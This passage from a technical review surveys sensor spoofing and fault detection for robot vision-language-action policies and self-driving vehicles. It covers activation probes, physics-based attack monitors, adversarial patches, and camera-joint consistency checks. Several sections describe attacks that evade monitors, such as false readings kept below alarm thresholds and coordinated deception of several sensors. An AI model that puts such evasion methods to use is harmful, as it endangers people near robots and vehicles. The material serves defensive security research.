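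VLA-TuG also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a failed grasp, the wrong object or no progress, but none of the ten is a sensor fault. In one of the data sets, something blocked the scene camera's view in half of the runs. The most common failure label in that set was "stuck or no progress", which describes what the arm did but doesn't identify the camera as the cause.

### Unfamiliar activations and inconsistent plans

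A monitor can also work without a trained probe. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine two scores. The first measures how far the activations just before the action output lie from those on the training data:

d² = (h − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − m).

Here m is the average of the training activations and C is their covariance, which records how they vary together. When the policy produces a new action chunk, the unused end of the old one covers some of the same moments, and the second score measures how much the two chunks' planned hand positions differ at those moments. An alarm goes off if either score crosses its threshold.

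The first score could in principle detect a contradiction. Suppose the activations are just the two readings from the gripper example, with the same sensor noise, and the gripper's true distance in training averages 43 centimetres with a standard deviation of 10. If both sensors read 53 centimetres, d is 1.0. If they read 40 and 46, d is 2.7, even though each reading is closer to the average, because C reflects that the two normally rise and fall together. The classical residual also gave 2.7 standard deviations.

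Real activations reflect many things at once, though, so an unfamiliar tablecloth could also raise d. It's also uncertain whether both readings survive to the last layer, because *STAR* found that visual evidence fades in the late layers of VLA policies.

Seligmann and colleagues set each threshold from 20 successful runs, with a nominal false-alarm limit of 5 percent. With so few runs, the standard formula sets the threshold at the highest score, so one unusual run can raise it a lot. This may be why the activation score detected only 3 percent of π0.5's failures on a real task with blocks, while the score for inconsistent plans detected 82 percent. The combined monitor detected 89 percent of failures on a kitchen task but 33 percent on one with a mixer. On a drawer task, it detected 69 percent and raised false alarms in a third of successful runs.

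The researchers say their monitor can miss failures in which both activations and plans stay consistent, such as when a policy confidently stops. It may also miss the first second of a camera freeze, since the policies' commands barely changed during that second in Suh and colleagues' experiments.

### When the activations are more accurate than the action

A network sometimes contains better information than its actions suggest. In *ProbeAct*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer probe to estimate the positions of objects from OpenVLA-OFT's activations, using true positions from the simulator. In 300 runs with rearranged objects, they compared the probe's error with the distance between the target object and the place where the gripper first closed.

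| Runs | Probe's error (cm) | Gripper's distance from the object (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| Failed | 10.4 | 34.9 |

The paper's text gives the probe's error in failed runs as 12.4 centimetres. Zhang and colleagues conclude that when the policy reaches for the wrong place, the network still has the spatial information but fails to turn it into the correct motion. The size of the gap in failed runs makes this plausible. But the probe's error also triples in those runs, so the encoding is worse too. The comparison also favours the probe, because it was trained on true positions and only has to locate an object, whereas the policy has to steer the hand there over many steps.

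ProbeAct then uses the estimated positions in an explicit check. If the hand rises after a grasp but the object's estimated height stays the same, the program treats the gripper as empty and corrects the movement. Together with similar checks, this raised success from 69.6 to 74.1 percent on LIBERO-plus, a version of LIBERO with changed cameras, lighting and layouts.

This check compares the robot's own readings with an estimate from the scene camera's image, so a frozen camera could make the check fail. The program would then attribute the failure to the grasp, even if the gripper is holding the object, because the object never rises in the frozen image.

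### Conflicts inside multimodal language models

More direct evidence about conflict comes from models that answer questions about images, the kind of model from which researchers build VLA policies. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, gave three such models questions in which two of three sources (the image, the text and the model's general knowledge) contradicted each other. The models wrote out their reasoning, and another language model marked the passages that relied on incompatible facts. A model can rely on such facts without mentioning that they clash, so a marked passage doesn't show that the model pointed out the conflict.

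A linear probe then sorted each token of the reasoning into four classes, one for each of three kinds of conflict and one for no conflict. Taking the highest score within each marked passage gave an AUROC between 0.932 and 0.988. A probe with several layers did about as well, so a weighted sum seems to be enough to extract the signal. The signal was strongest in the network's middle to late layers.

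The probe did much worse on individual tokens, missing 46.6 percent of those in a conflict and flagging 11.3 percent of the others. Only about 4 to 7 percent of tokens belonged to a conflict, so most flags would be false. A live alarm would be closer to this token-level test, because nobody would have marked the relevant passages in advance. Every question also contained a conflict of some kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probe could tell contradictory inputs from consistent ones, as a robot would need to.

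In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) tested whether a readable signal affects a model's output. They gave three models the same multiple-choice questions once as sound and once as a picture, and the two answers sometimes differed. A probe could predict from the activations when the answers would differ, and it predicted this better from the part of the activations that doesn't encode the answer than from the part that does.

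The researchers then shifted the activations,

h′ = h + αBδ,

where the columns of B are the chosen directions, δ sets the mix of them and α sets the size of the shift. Shifts along the directions that encode the answer often changed it. Shifts of the same size along the directions that predicted disagreement had almost no effect, about as little as shifts in random directions.

This is a clear example of a probe extracting information that seems to have little effect on the model's answer. But the model never received contradictory inputs, because each run contained either the sound or the picture. The disagreement existed only between runs, and the probe received activations from both.

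### From these models to robot policies

The models that VLA policies start from seem to encode conflicts between images and text. This doesn't establish that the policies encode sensor conflicts, because the signal would also have to survive robot training and extend to kinds of sensor reading that the original models never received.

Robot training changes what a probe can extract. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared π0.5 with PaliGemma, the image-and-text model it is built on. A linear probe explained 83 percent of the variation in task progress from π0.5's activations and 69 percent from PaliGemma's. Learning to act may therefore strengthen a signal useful for acting. A signal of sensor conflict is rarely useful in demonstrations with working sensors, so the same training might leave it unchanged or weaken it.

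A policy's design also limits where a conflict could appear. In π0, the image tokens receive no information from the joint angles, so no probe on those tokens can find a conflict between camera and joints. VLA-TuG's probe on GR00T has the same limit because it reads only the vision-language model, and the joint data go straight to the action module. That probe could still respond to a conflict between the two cameras, and its recurrent part might detect an image that never changes. The version of π0.5 that receives joint data in its prompt is a better place to look for a conflict between camera and joints.

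The models that Tang and colleagues tested also wrote hundreds of words of reasoning, so signs of a conflict had many places to appear. Most of the robot policies discussed here output only motion, but Alpamayo R1, a driving policy from NVIDIA, writes an explanation along with the path it plans. In tests that disturbed its sensor inputs, the planned path deviated 5.3 times more when the explanation changed than when it didn't.

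A change in the explanation might therefore serve as a warning. But a severe disturbance would probably alter both the explanation and the path, so the figure doesn't show that one controls the other. A car on the road would also have no explanation from undisturbed sensors for comparison, and a changed explanation might not mention the sensors.

None of these studies trained a probe to separate conflicting from matching sensor readings in a VLA policy, but Suh and colleagues' transplant experiment suggests π0.5's backbone as a place to look.

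## What spoofing research on vehicles shows

The robot-arm experiments above mostly concern accidental faults, but security researchers have spent years deliberately deceiving the sensors of cars and drones. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) review 121 papers on the subject from 2015 to 2025 and assume a modular vehicle, in which separate programs estimate the vehicle's position, detect objects, predict how those objects will move, plan a path and steer. An engineer can follow a false reading through these stages and find what stopped it or let it through.

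### From a false position to the wrong lane

A self-driving car usually combines satellite positioning with inertial sensors and with LiDAR scans that it matches to a map. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) showed that false satellite signals can mislead production-grade positioning software that combines these sensors, although many engineers had believed the other sensors would outweigh the false signals. The attack, FusionRipper, biased the combined position estimate so far that a car following it would leave the road or break traffic rules, and it triggered no alarm. Its average success rate was over 80 percent for both intended outcomes.

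The inverse-variance weighting described earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose the LiDAR match is normally accurate to 0.1 metres and the satellite receiver to 1 metre. The satellite reading then gets a weight of about 1 percent, and a false shift of 3 metres moves the combined position by only 3 centimetres. On a road with few landmarks, the LiDAR match might be accurate only to 2 metres. The satellite reading's weight then rises to 80 percent, and the same false shift moves the combined position by 2.4 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane.

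The consistency test weakens at the same time. The two sensors disagree by 3.0 combined standard deviations in the first case but only 1.3 in the second, so a threshold of 2.5 catches only the first. Worse, when the landmarks return, the correct LiDAR position lies 2.7 standard deviations from the corrupted estimate, so the same threshold would reject the LiDAR.

Real fusion software also uses a model of the car's motion, which protects well against sudden jumps but less well against small errors that accumulate. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attacker's main difficulty is keeping the deception going.

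Later stages usually treat the position estimate as correct. The planner steers towards the centre of the lane, so if the estimate is 2.4 metres too far left, the car drives 2.4 metres too far right. Zhang and colleagues point out that object detection and prediction also depend on the car's own position. An error in that position can therefore misplace other vehicles.

### How a false obstacle reaches the brakes

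A false obstacle has to get through more stages than a false position. Suppose false LiDAR data resemble a car ahead. The detector has to accept the data, and the fusion step has to keep them even though the camera shows an empty road. A tracker then links detections from one frame to the next, a predictor estimates where the object will be in a few seconds, and the planner decides whether to brake.

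Zhang and colleagues drew each attack as a graph of such steps and wrote down the condition for passing each one. At the fusion step, the false sensor data has to dominate the combined result. An attack that makes an object vanish from the LiDAR data fails if the object still shows up in the camera image. Researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning against a system with fusion. Success against a single sensor is therefore weak evidence of how a car with several would behave.

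Fusing sensor data doesn't guarantee protection against spoofing either. The review cites work by Hallyburton and colleagues in which false LiDAR data dominated the fused result even though the camera data were correct.

Tracking can help or harm, because a tracker usually ignores an object that appears in only one frame but keeps an object it has already accepted through frames in which the detector misses it. Prediction can also enlarge a small error in an object's position or speed when the software projects the object's motion forward.

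### When two sensors agree on something false

In the cases so far, one sensor has given false data while the others were accurate. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated a case where the camera and LiDAR supply matching evidence of an object that isn't there. They edited 400 scenes from KITTI, a collection of recordings from a car, adding a false car to half of them and a false pedestrian to the other half. They then ran a detection system built on PointPillars, a widely used network for finding objects in LiDAR data.

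The system accepted the false object in 342 scenes, or 85.5 percent. It detected 88 percent of the false cars, with an average confidence of 0.75, and 83 percent of the false pedestrians, with an average of 0.56. A detection counted only if its confidence was above 0.5.

The study is narrower than the headline figure suggests. It involved no vehicle, so nobody knows whether a car would have braked. It also included no separate consistency check that could have raised an alarm. Khan and Hasan didn't report what happened when only one of the two sensors was false, so the experiment can't show how much the agreement between the sensors contributed. They took the false objects from recordings of real cars and pedestrians, the kinds of objects the network had learned to detect.

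The result does fit the limit described earlier. If false readings match a situation that could really occur, no test that uses only those readings can expose them. Agreement between sensors is therefore good evidence only to the extent that a single cause can't falsify all their readings. Falsifying both sensors' readings at once is like the common-cause failures that weaken a vote. Even if it is rare, it can account for most false agreement, and making each sensor more accurate would barely help.

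Sensors can also agree because they both miss the same object. Zhang and colleagues cite a physical object that neither camera nor LiDAR detection registered, so both showed a clear road.

It isn't always obvious which sensors are independent. Some vehicles use satellite positions to correct LiDAR scans for their own movement, and Zhang and colleagues describe research in which false satellite positions distorted the LiDAR data through this correction. Comparing the two sensors would then be a less reliable check than it seems. They doubt that this attack is practical, because it assumed access to the victim's LiDAR image.

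### Checking readings against the vehicle's physics

A vehicle's own motion offers another check. Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that a physical system always holds, because its state changes according to physical laws. A drone that keeps its height in still air, for example, accelerates sideways at about

a = g × tan(tilt),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. To accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, it has to tilt by 5.8 degrees. If the satellite receiver reports that acceleration while the drone is level, then the receiver, the tilt measurement or the assumption of still air is wrong.

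Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, turned this idea into a general monitor based on what they call control invariants. The monitor runs a model of the vehicle and its controller, like the observers described earlier but without their correction after every reading:

x̂ ← A x̂ + B u,  ŷ = C x̂ + D u.

Here u is the target, such as a roll angle the drone should reach, x̂ is the predicted state, and ŷ is the predicted reading. The researchers fitted the matrices to recordings of 20 ordinary missions per vehicle, though for one drone about five were enough. The monitor averages the squared difference between the real and predicted readings over a window and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

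When the window ends, after between 0.5 and 4.7 seconds depending on the vehicle, the model restarts from the measured state.

Choi and colleagues tested 11 combinations of vehicle and control software, covering drones and ground rovers and including four physical vehicles. The monitor raised no false alarms in 20 new healthy missions per combination. In another 20 missions per combination, it detected every attack, taking 0.2 seconds on average. With only 220 healthy missions, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.4 percent per mission.

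In tests by Choi and colleagues, detecting false sensor readings was not enough to protect the vehicles. A real quadcopter given false inertial readings crashed even though the alarm came after 0.1 seconds. A real rover given false satellite positions left its route and finished in the wrong place, with an alarm after 0.6 seconds. The monitor had no way to respond to an attack, and the researchers left that problem to other work.

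Choi and colleagues also discuss three gaps. Strong wind that the training missions didn't include may cause false alarms. In a test with a sharp turn, the prediction error stayed small in winds up to 25 metres per second but rose markedly at 30. Changing the load alters how the vehicle moves and may require another model. False readings that imitate the vehicle's normal behaviour closely enough would leave only small errors. They consider this difficult for an outsider, who would need to know the vehicle's dynamics, controller and current commands.

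### SAVIOR and errors below the threshold

*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) starts from that last gap. It keeps the comparison with physics but changes the model and the alarm.

The earlier model was linear, and drones are not. A drone's vertical acceleration is

a_z = (thrust / mass) × cos(roll) × cos(pitch) − g.

If the thrust equals the drone's weight and the drone rolls by 30 degrees, it accelerates downward at 1.3 metres per second squared. A linear model fitted to level flight predicts no fall. The monitor's threshold has to be high enough to tolerate such errors, so larger false readings can go undetected. SAVIOR uses the full equations of motion and fits only their unknown constants, such as mass and drag.

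SAVIOR's alarm uses a cumulative sum of each sensor's prediction errors, like the one described for classical fault detection. The sum has no fixed window, so evidence that builds up slowly isn't lost when a window ends.

The researchers compared SAVIOR with their own version of the 2018 method on a drone. SAVIOR detected nearly all attacks with a false-alarm rate below 2 percent. The older method reached a similar detection rate only when its false-alarm rate was about 40 percent. SAVIOR also did better on a small self-driving car.

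This seems to conflict with the perfect scores that Choi and colleagues reported. The kind of attack probably explains much of the difference. Many of the false readings in the 2018 tests were large, including random roll angles of up to a full turn, while Quinonez and colleagues also used small constant offsets. Quinonez and colleagues also gave the older method a fixed three-second window, whereas Choi and colleagues had chosen a window for each vehicle.

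In two further tests, the monitor detected false satellite positions and false camera images. The false positions made a drone land away from its destination, and the monitor raised an alarm after 0.2 seconds. The false images made the small car steer away from the line it was following, and the alarm came after 0.1 seconds. The camera test is relevant to robots that rely on cameras. Software had already turned each image into a number, the car's distance from the line, so the monitor could compare changes in that number with the steering.

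Quinonez and colleagues then tried false readings that stayed just below each monitor's alarm threshold. With the older method, false altitude readings made the drone crash without any alarm. With SAVIOR, the drone's altitude changed only slightly and recovered afterwards. SAVIOR didn't detect this attack either, but its tighter predictions limited how much error could go undetected. For a safety engineer, that limit may be the more useful measure, since some undetected error is unavoidable when both the model and the sensors are imperfect.

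In simulation, a sudden gust of wind still set off false alarms because the model treated the propellers as the only cause of the drone's motion. Adding a simulated wind sensor eliminated these false alarms. SAVIOR also works only if at least one combination of sensor and motor signals can reveal the deception, so it offers no protection if someone falsifies all of them.

### Recovery and other defences

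An alarm helps only if the vehicle can respond to it. In *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles* (2020), Choi, Kate and colleagues report that their software recovered vehicles from attacks on multiple sensors during different manoeuvres and prevented crashes. Two later projects also aim at recovery. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) starts from a diagnosis of the attack, and *SpecGuard* (2024) takes the vehicle's specifications into account.

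Other defences work closer to the sensor. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) presents SVF, a method that reduced the average success rate of attacks on LiDAR detection to around 2.3 percent. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes lane detection as a defence against false positions. If a car's position estimate puts it in the middle of the lane, it should detect painted lines at about the same distance on each side.

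Researchers disagree about how much work exists on defences that check consistency between sensors. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and identifies the lack of such defences as a gap. Zhang and colleagues list consistency checks as an established family of defences, but most of their examples compare one sensor's output over time or with the surrounding scene, and only two cover several types of sensor. Monitors that compare readings with vehicle physics mostly protect the vehicle's estimate of its own motion. They would miss a false pedestrian, because it doesn't violate any law about how the car moves.

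### How realistic the attacks are

Spoofing happens outside laboratories. Quinonez and colleagues mention reports of false satellite signals that affected the navigation of more than 24 ships in the Black Sea. Experts suspected that the signals were meant to counter drones. For most other sensors, the evidence comes from research, and it matters whether anything was moving during the experiments.

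Much of the research, including Khan and Hasan's, uses simulation or edited recordings. Such studies show how software responds to false data but assume that someone can produce that data. The drone and rover experiments used real moving vehicles, but the researchers inserted the false readings in software. These tests show much more about the detectors than about how easily an outsider could deceive the sensors.

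Physical tests often leave out movement. Zhang and colleagues describe the first physical demonstration of an attack on motion prediction, in which objects placed around a parked car distorted its shape in the LiDAR data. The prediction software then forecast movement that never came, which caused unnecessary hard braking. But Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, may skip prediction for objects that aren't moving fast enough, so Zhang and colleagues expect the same parked car wouldn't have caused the problem there. Apollo also smooths each object's path before predicting its movement. Earlier attacks targeted a neural predictor that Apollo uses only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings.

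A moving vehicle is harder to deceive. Its view keeps changing, so a false image that works from one position may fail from another. Many attacks have to succeed in frame after frame, and earlier work on motion prediction found it much harder to sustain an error over six frames than to cause it in one. To force hard braking, a false object also has to appear close to the car, where LiDAR data are dense and cameras record more detail. Spoofing of satellite navigation is often accurate only to within metres.

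Attacks on moving vehicles may still be possible. Zhang and colleagues cite attacks that misled camera-based detection even as distances and angles changed. Their review supports the narrower conclusion that an attack is weak evidence of danger on the road if it succeeds against one component, in one frame, when the attacker has full knowledge of the software. An attack's failure to cause harm in a simplified test is equally weak evidence of safety.

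### Physical interference with VLA policies

Lu, Chen and colleagues extended this research to vision-language-action policies in *Phantom Menace* (2025; AAAI conference proceedings, 2026). They simulated the effects of eight kinds of physical interference in LIBERO, then interfered with the sensors of a real arm. Six kinds affected the camera images, and two affected the spoken instruction, which a microphone recorded and separate software converted to text.

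The first number in each table cell is the percentage of simulated tasks completed, averaged over four LIBERO task sets. For the camera effects, this is the result at the strongest level tested. The second number is the percentage of ten trials in which the real arm picked up a block and placed it.

| Effect on the input | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 / 50 | 97 / 80 | 94 / 100 | 86 / 100 |
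| Washed-out picture | 0 / 0 | 48 / 0 | 53 / 0 | 61 / 0 |
| Pattern over the picture | 39 / 0 | 93 / 10 | 91 / 10 | 84 / 0 |
| Stripes in the wrong colours | 46 / 0 | 96 / 0 | 93 / 60 | 84 / 0 |
| Coloured band | 6 / 0 | 83 / 0 | 76 / 30 | 78 / 0 |
| Missing and displaced rows | 2 / 0 | 66 / 0 | 76 / 0 | 76 / 0 |
| Blur | 0 / 0 | 45 / 0 | 61 / 10 | 68 / 0 |
| Instruction lost | 0 / 0 | 62 / 70 | 18 / 0 | 38 / 30 |
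| False instruction added | 47 / 30 | 2 / 0 | 78 / 90 | 86 / 90 |

The real and simulated results align well for the instructions but not for the cameras, although Lu and colleagues describe them as strongly aligned. With a pattern over the camera image, π0-FAST completed 84 percent of simulated tasks but failed all ten real trials, a difference far too large to be chance. The simulation may have made the interference too mild. The real policies had also learned their task from only about an hour of demonstrations, which could have made them more fragile. Either way, the simulated scores are a poor guide to how these policies cope with real camera interference.

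On the real arm, the interference made the gripper let go of objects or made the arm hit things, pick up the wrong object, or move erratically. None of the policies had an alarm, and the researchers didn't test a detector.

A policy can complete a task without noticing that its instruction is missing. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 98 percent of the Object tasks but only 10 percent of the Goal tasks. Each Object scene goes with one instruction, so the policy could infer the task from the image, but a Goal scene can go with several. When a false instruction not to move was added, OpenVLA-OFT nearly always failed, whereas π0 mostly carried on with the original task.

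Lu and colleagues attribute the greater resilience of π0 and π0-FAST to their use of several cameras, and that of OpenVLA-OFT to its extra camera and joint data. This is plausible, but the policies differ in many other ways. The experiment didn't remove one input at a time, so it can't show that any policy compared a damaged picture with its other readings.

As a defence, the researchers trained the policies further on data in which 30 percent of the examples had damaged images. OpenVLA improved most. With medium blur, its average rose from almost zero to 44 percent, while its performance on clean images fell by about three points. OpenVLA's only sensor is a single camera, so it must have learned to extract more from blurred pictures rather than to compare sensors. The tests used the same six kinds of damage as the training, so they don't show how far the benefit extends to new kinds of damage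 or to a picture that is sharp but false.

### What carries over to end-to-end policies

Zhang and colleagues exclude end-to-end driving from their review, so applying its findings to VLA policies takes some care. The lesson about shared deception still applies fully, because a policy that receives two matching false images is no more able to detect the deception than a car that receives a false camera image and a matching false LiDAR scan.

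The physics-based monitors should partly carry over to learned policies. They use commands and sensor readings, and it makes little difference whether a person, a planner or a neural network chose the commands. A conventional servo loop still moves each joint under a VLA policy, and engineers could model its response much as Choi and colleagues modelled a drone's. Contact with objects would disturb such a monitor, as wind disturbs a drone's. A check on the joints also wouldn't cover the camera. SAVIOR could test the small car's camera only because other software had already measured the distance to the line, and a VLA policy has no comparable output.

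π0 lacks the filters between stages that a modular car has, such as a tracker that can discard an object appearing in a single frame. One false image at the wrong moment could therefore affect all of π0's motion until the next set of readings. But an attack that exploits a quirk of one module, such as a particular motion predictor, has no obvious target in a policy without that module.

Defences for robots also need harder tests than they have had. In *SoK*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) reviewed 89 studies relevant to the security of humanoid robots. They found that researchers typically test sensor defences against one type of attack at a time, not against coordinated deception of several sensors. *Phantom Menace* also reports each kind of interference separately, and none of its camera tests supplied a sharp, believable picture of the wrong scene.

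## Checking a policy's camera against its joint sensors

A VLA policy does not output the gripper's position in the camera image, so an outside monitor has no camera-based number to compare with the joint readings. Two systems, from July and November 2026, supply one without changing the policy's weights. Each adds a residual test around the policy that uses the joint angles to predict what the camera should show and treats a large mismatch as a sign that the image is wrong.

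### Where the robot should appear and where it seems to be

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) presents a test for detecting patches. A patch is a pattern in the camera's view that makes a policy fail, often on tasks the attacker knew nothing about. The researchers found that patches distort how the policy's image features represent the robot.

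The test starts from a 3D model of the robot's wrist, palm and gripper. Software picks points on their surfaces and projects each one into the picture:

u = Π(K, T_CB T_BL(q) p).

Here p is a point on the robot part and q the joint angles. T_BL(q) is the part's position and orientation relative to the robot's base, T_CB is the stored camera calibration, K describes the lens, and Π is perspective projection. The policy's image encoder divides the picture into a grid of cells, one per token. Every cell that contains a projected point belongs to the expected robot region, M.

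The picture supplies the other estimate. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 normal frames per task suite and recorded the typical features of robot cells and background cells. A new cell k with features z_k then gets a score for how much it resembles the robot:

R_k = d_B²(z_k) − d_R²(z_k).

d_B and d_R are the cell's distances from typical background and robot features, scaled by how those features normally vary. A softmax function turns these scores into weights w_k that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the most robot-like cells. The residual is

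D = √( Σ_k w_k × min_{j in M} |c_k − c_j|² ),

where c_k is the centre of cell k. Weight inside the expected region adds nothing to D, and weight outside it counts by the square of its distance.

Suppose the gripper fills three cells in a row, each covering five centimetres of the table. If the camera freezes and the arm then moves 20 centimetres along that row, the robot-like cells lie two, three and four cells outside the expected region, so D is √(29/3), or 3.1 cells. A one-cell shift, close to the six centimetres in the earlier example, leaves two of the three cells inside the region, so D is only 0.6 cells. The test therefore suits large conflicts much better than small ones.

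The policy supplies only its image features. A separate monitor compares them with joint readings taken directly from the robot, so an alarm doesn't show that the policy noticed anything. Because the monitor doesn't get the joint readings through the policy, it can also protect OpenVLA, which receives no joint data.

### Comparison with detectors that use only the picture

Wang and colleagues compared their test with five detectors that use no joint data. Each comparison used 280 normal and 280 attacked images per task suite. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four LIBERO suites. The patch columns are also averaged over seven patches for OpenVLA and three for π0.

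| Detector | What it looks for | OpenVLA, patches | OpenVLA, added arm | π0, patches | π0, added arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera against joints | Robot features in the wrong place | 0.996 | 0.974 | 0.994 | 0.950 |
| Deep kNN | Features unlike those of normal images | 0.970 | 0.781 | 0.999 | 0.713 |
| Jedi | Regions with unusually irregular detail | 0.958 | 0.501 | 0.962 | 0.497 |
| Feature Squeezing | Outputs that change when the image is simplified | 0.919 | 0.533 | 0.757 | 0.621 |
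| ARMOR | Unusual concentrations of attention | 0.892 | 0.509 | 0.624 | 0.477 |
| LGS | Abrupt local changes in the image | 0.623 | 0.502 | 0.843 | 0.543 |

Joint-sensor data help little in detecting patches compared with the best image-only detector, Deep kNN. Deep kNN nearly matched the check that uses joint data on OpenVLA and did slightly better on π0, perhaps because the π0 patches look so irregular that their features stand out even without joint data.

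The added-arm columns are better evidence for the cross-check. For this test, the researchers inserted a second robotic arm into the picture. It looks like a normal arm, so most detectors that use only the picture did little better than guessing, and Deep kNN fell to 0.78 and 0.71. The joint angles determine where the real arm must be, so checking the picture against them can reveal the extra one. Of all the tests of this system, this one comes closest to using a picture that looks normal but is false.

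Wang and colleagues chose the alarm threshold by adding random noise patches to normal images and keeping false alarms on those images below 5 percent. They used no attacked images in this step. With this threshold, the detector flagged 97.8 percent of attacked images and 1.7 percent of normal images for OpenVLA, and 93.8 percent and 0.9 percent for π0. OpenVLA takes a new picture before every small movement, so a run of 100 movements without an attack would still average nearly two false alarms.

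Those false alarms seem to do little harm, because the software responds mildly, by hiding some cells outside the expected robot region from the image encoder. It starts with the cells that contribute most to D, and stops when D falls below the threshold or it has hidden a set maximum. With normal pictures, this changed success rates by no more than three percentage points. With attacked pictures, OpenVLA completed 40 to 75 percent of tasks, depending on the attack and the suite, compared with at most 10 percent without the defence. With the added arm, π0 completed 73 to 95 percent of tasks, compared with 25 to 61 percent without the defence.

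Without refitting, the test's AUROC stayed between 0.905 and 1.000 when lighting and backgrounds changed. But AUROC depends only on how the scores rank. If new lighting raised every score equally, AUROC would stay the same while more normal pictures crossed the fixed threshold. The false-alarm rates above come from the original scenes, so they don't show whether this happened.

On a real WidowX arm, OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 normal trials, but in 5 of 20 with an adversarial patch in view. When the defence was added, the monitor detected the attack in all 20 trials and the arm succeeded in 16. These trials used one patch and one task. In simulation, patches designed with knowledge of the check either remained detectable or lost much of their effect on the policy.

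### ActFovea compares pictures, joints and actions over time

A single picture can show that the robot is in the wrong place, but not whether the picture is late, frozen or altered. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActFovea*, use recent history to tell these apart. Their software compares several kinds of evidence:

- whether the gripper appears where the joint angles and camera calibration put it;
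- whether its image moves in the direction and by the amount that recent actions predict;
- whether the picture is fresh, judging by its timestamp, any missing motion, its estimated lag and its similarity to old frames;
- whether motion in the picture occurs near the gripper and its predicted path;
- whether the joint readings change as the actions imply.

A fixed weighted average turns the available evidence into a consistency score for each camera, and the software combines the cameras. If r is 1 minus the combined score and r̄ is its recent running average, the risk is

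R = β r̄ + (1 − β) r + p_camera + p_lag + p_calibration,

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The constant β sets how much the past counts, and the three penalties cover a missing camera image, an estimated lag and a calibration mismatch.

ActFovea then uses fixed rules to infer the type of disturbance from the pattern, as a table of fault signatures does. A measurable lag suggests delay, disagreement between the actions and the robot's motion suggests that something altered the actions, and persistently stale pictures suggest a freeze. For disturbances it treats as recoverable, it prepares corrected pictures, gets actions from the unchanged policy and checks those actions before the robot carries them out.

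Yu and colleagues tested π0 on 40 LIBERO tasks with 50 runs each, for a total of 2,000 runs per method and condition. The overlay added a partly transparent checked pattern to both camera images, the delay kept both images three frames behind the joint readings, and action drift smoothly altered the policy's planned movements. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Method | No disturbance | Overlay | Delay | Action drift |
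|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 93.0 | 49.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 |
| Limit and smooth all actions | 82.2 | 30.9 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| Take new pictures more often | 91.7 | 32.4 | 70.7 | 89.9 |
| Hold still when pictures are old or repeated | 93.1 | 48.5 | 0.0 | 84.9 |
| ActFovea | 93.8 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 90.1 |

The gain under action drift says little about comparing sensors, since simply taking new pictures more often did almost as well. The overlay result is much larger, but it depends on a repair suited to this kind of overlay. If α is the pattern's opacity, the software recovers each pixel with

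clean = (seen − α × pattern) / (1 − α).

If the seen brightness is 150, the pattern's brightness is 200 and α is 0.5, the clean brightness is 100. An opaque sticker has an α of 1, so the clean brightness behind it can't be recovered. The software also needs a clean picture from before the overlay appeared, and the tests always began with a short clean period.

Detecting the overlay was not enough to protect the policy. When Yu and colleagues removed the set of corrected pictures but kept the rest of the system, success under the overlay fell to 16.0 percent, compared with 49.3 percent for π0 with no protection. Checking the actions mattered more under delay, where removing that step lowered success from 86.0 to 78.5 percent.

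### Why a timestamp rule failed

A seemingly simpler solution, stopping the arm whenever its pictures are old, reduced success to zero under the three-frame delay. Every picture arrived late for the whole run, so the arm stayed stopped. Without the rule, π0 completed 76.2 percent of tasks using the same late pictures, so they were still useful.

How wrong an old picture is depends on the arm's speed as well as the picture's age. In 0.15 seconds, an arm moving at 0.3 metres per second covers 4.5 centimetres, but one approaching an object slowly, at 0.02 metres per second, covers only 3 millimetres. A useful test therefore has to consider how far the robot has moved since the camera took the picture, which the joint readings show. A timestamp can also be wrong, for instance if a faulty link puts a new time on an old picture.

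In the frozen-picture test, Yu and colleagues supplied the same old image from both cameras until the run ended. The right outcome was to stop, and ActFovea did so in all 2,000 runs. After detection, the arm took an average of two more small steps, compared with 259 when the researchers removed the stopping procedure. π0 on its own completed 3 percent of tasks and failed the rest without protection.

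The timestamp rule also scored zero here, partly because of how the researchers defined success. It held the arm still at 96.6 percent of its checks, but it had no final stopped state, so every run counted as an unprotected failure. The two methods therefore differ less in their physical behavior than their scores of 100 percent and zero suggest.

In this test, "safe" means only that the arm reached a stopped state within set limits on time and motion. Yu and colleagues don't claim a guarantee against collisions, and they count steps only from detection, which leaves out movement between the freeze and the alarm. ActFovea does seem to stop healthy runs only rarely. It completed between 93.0 and 93.8 percent of undisturbed tasks, so false stops can't have ended more than about 7 percent of them.

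### If the joint sensors are wrong

Both systems judge the camera image by the joint readings. *Detect, Reject, Correct* (Lee, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes an older system with a similar approach. Its network was trained to reconstruct a robot's camera image, depth image and force readings, and to drop whichever input it reconstructed unusually badly. In a simulated task of fitting a peg into a hole, dropping corrupted camera images raised the success rate from 29.3 to 80.7 percent.

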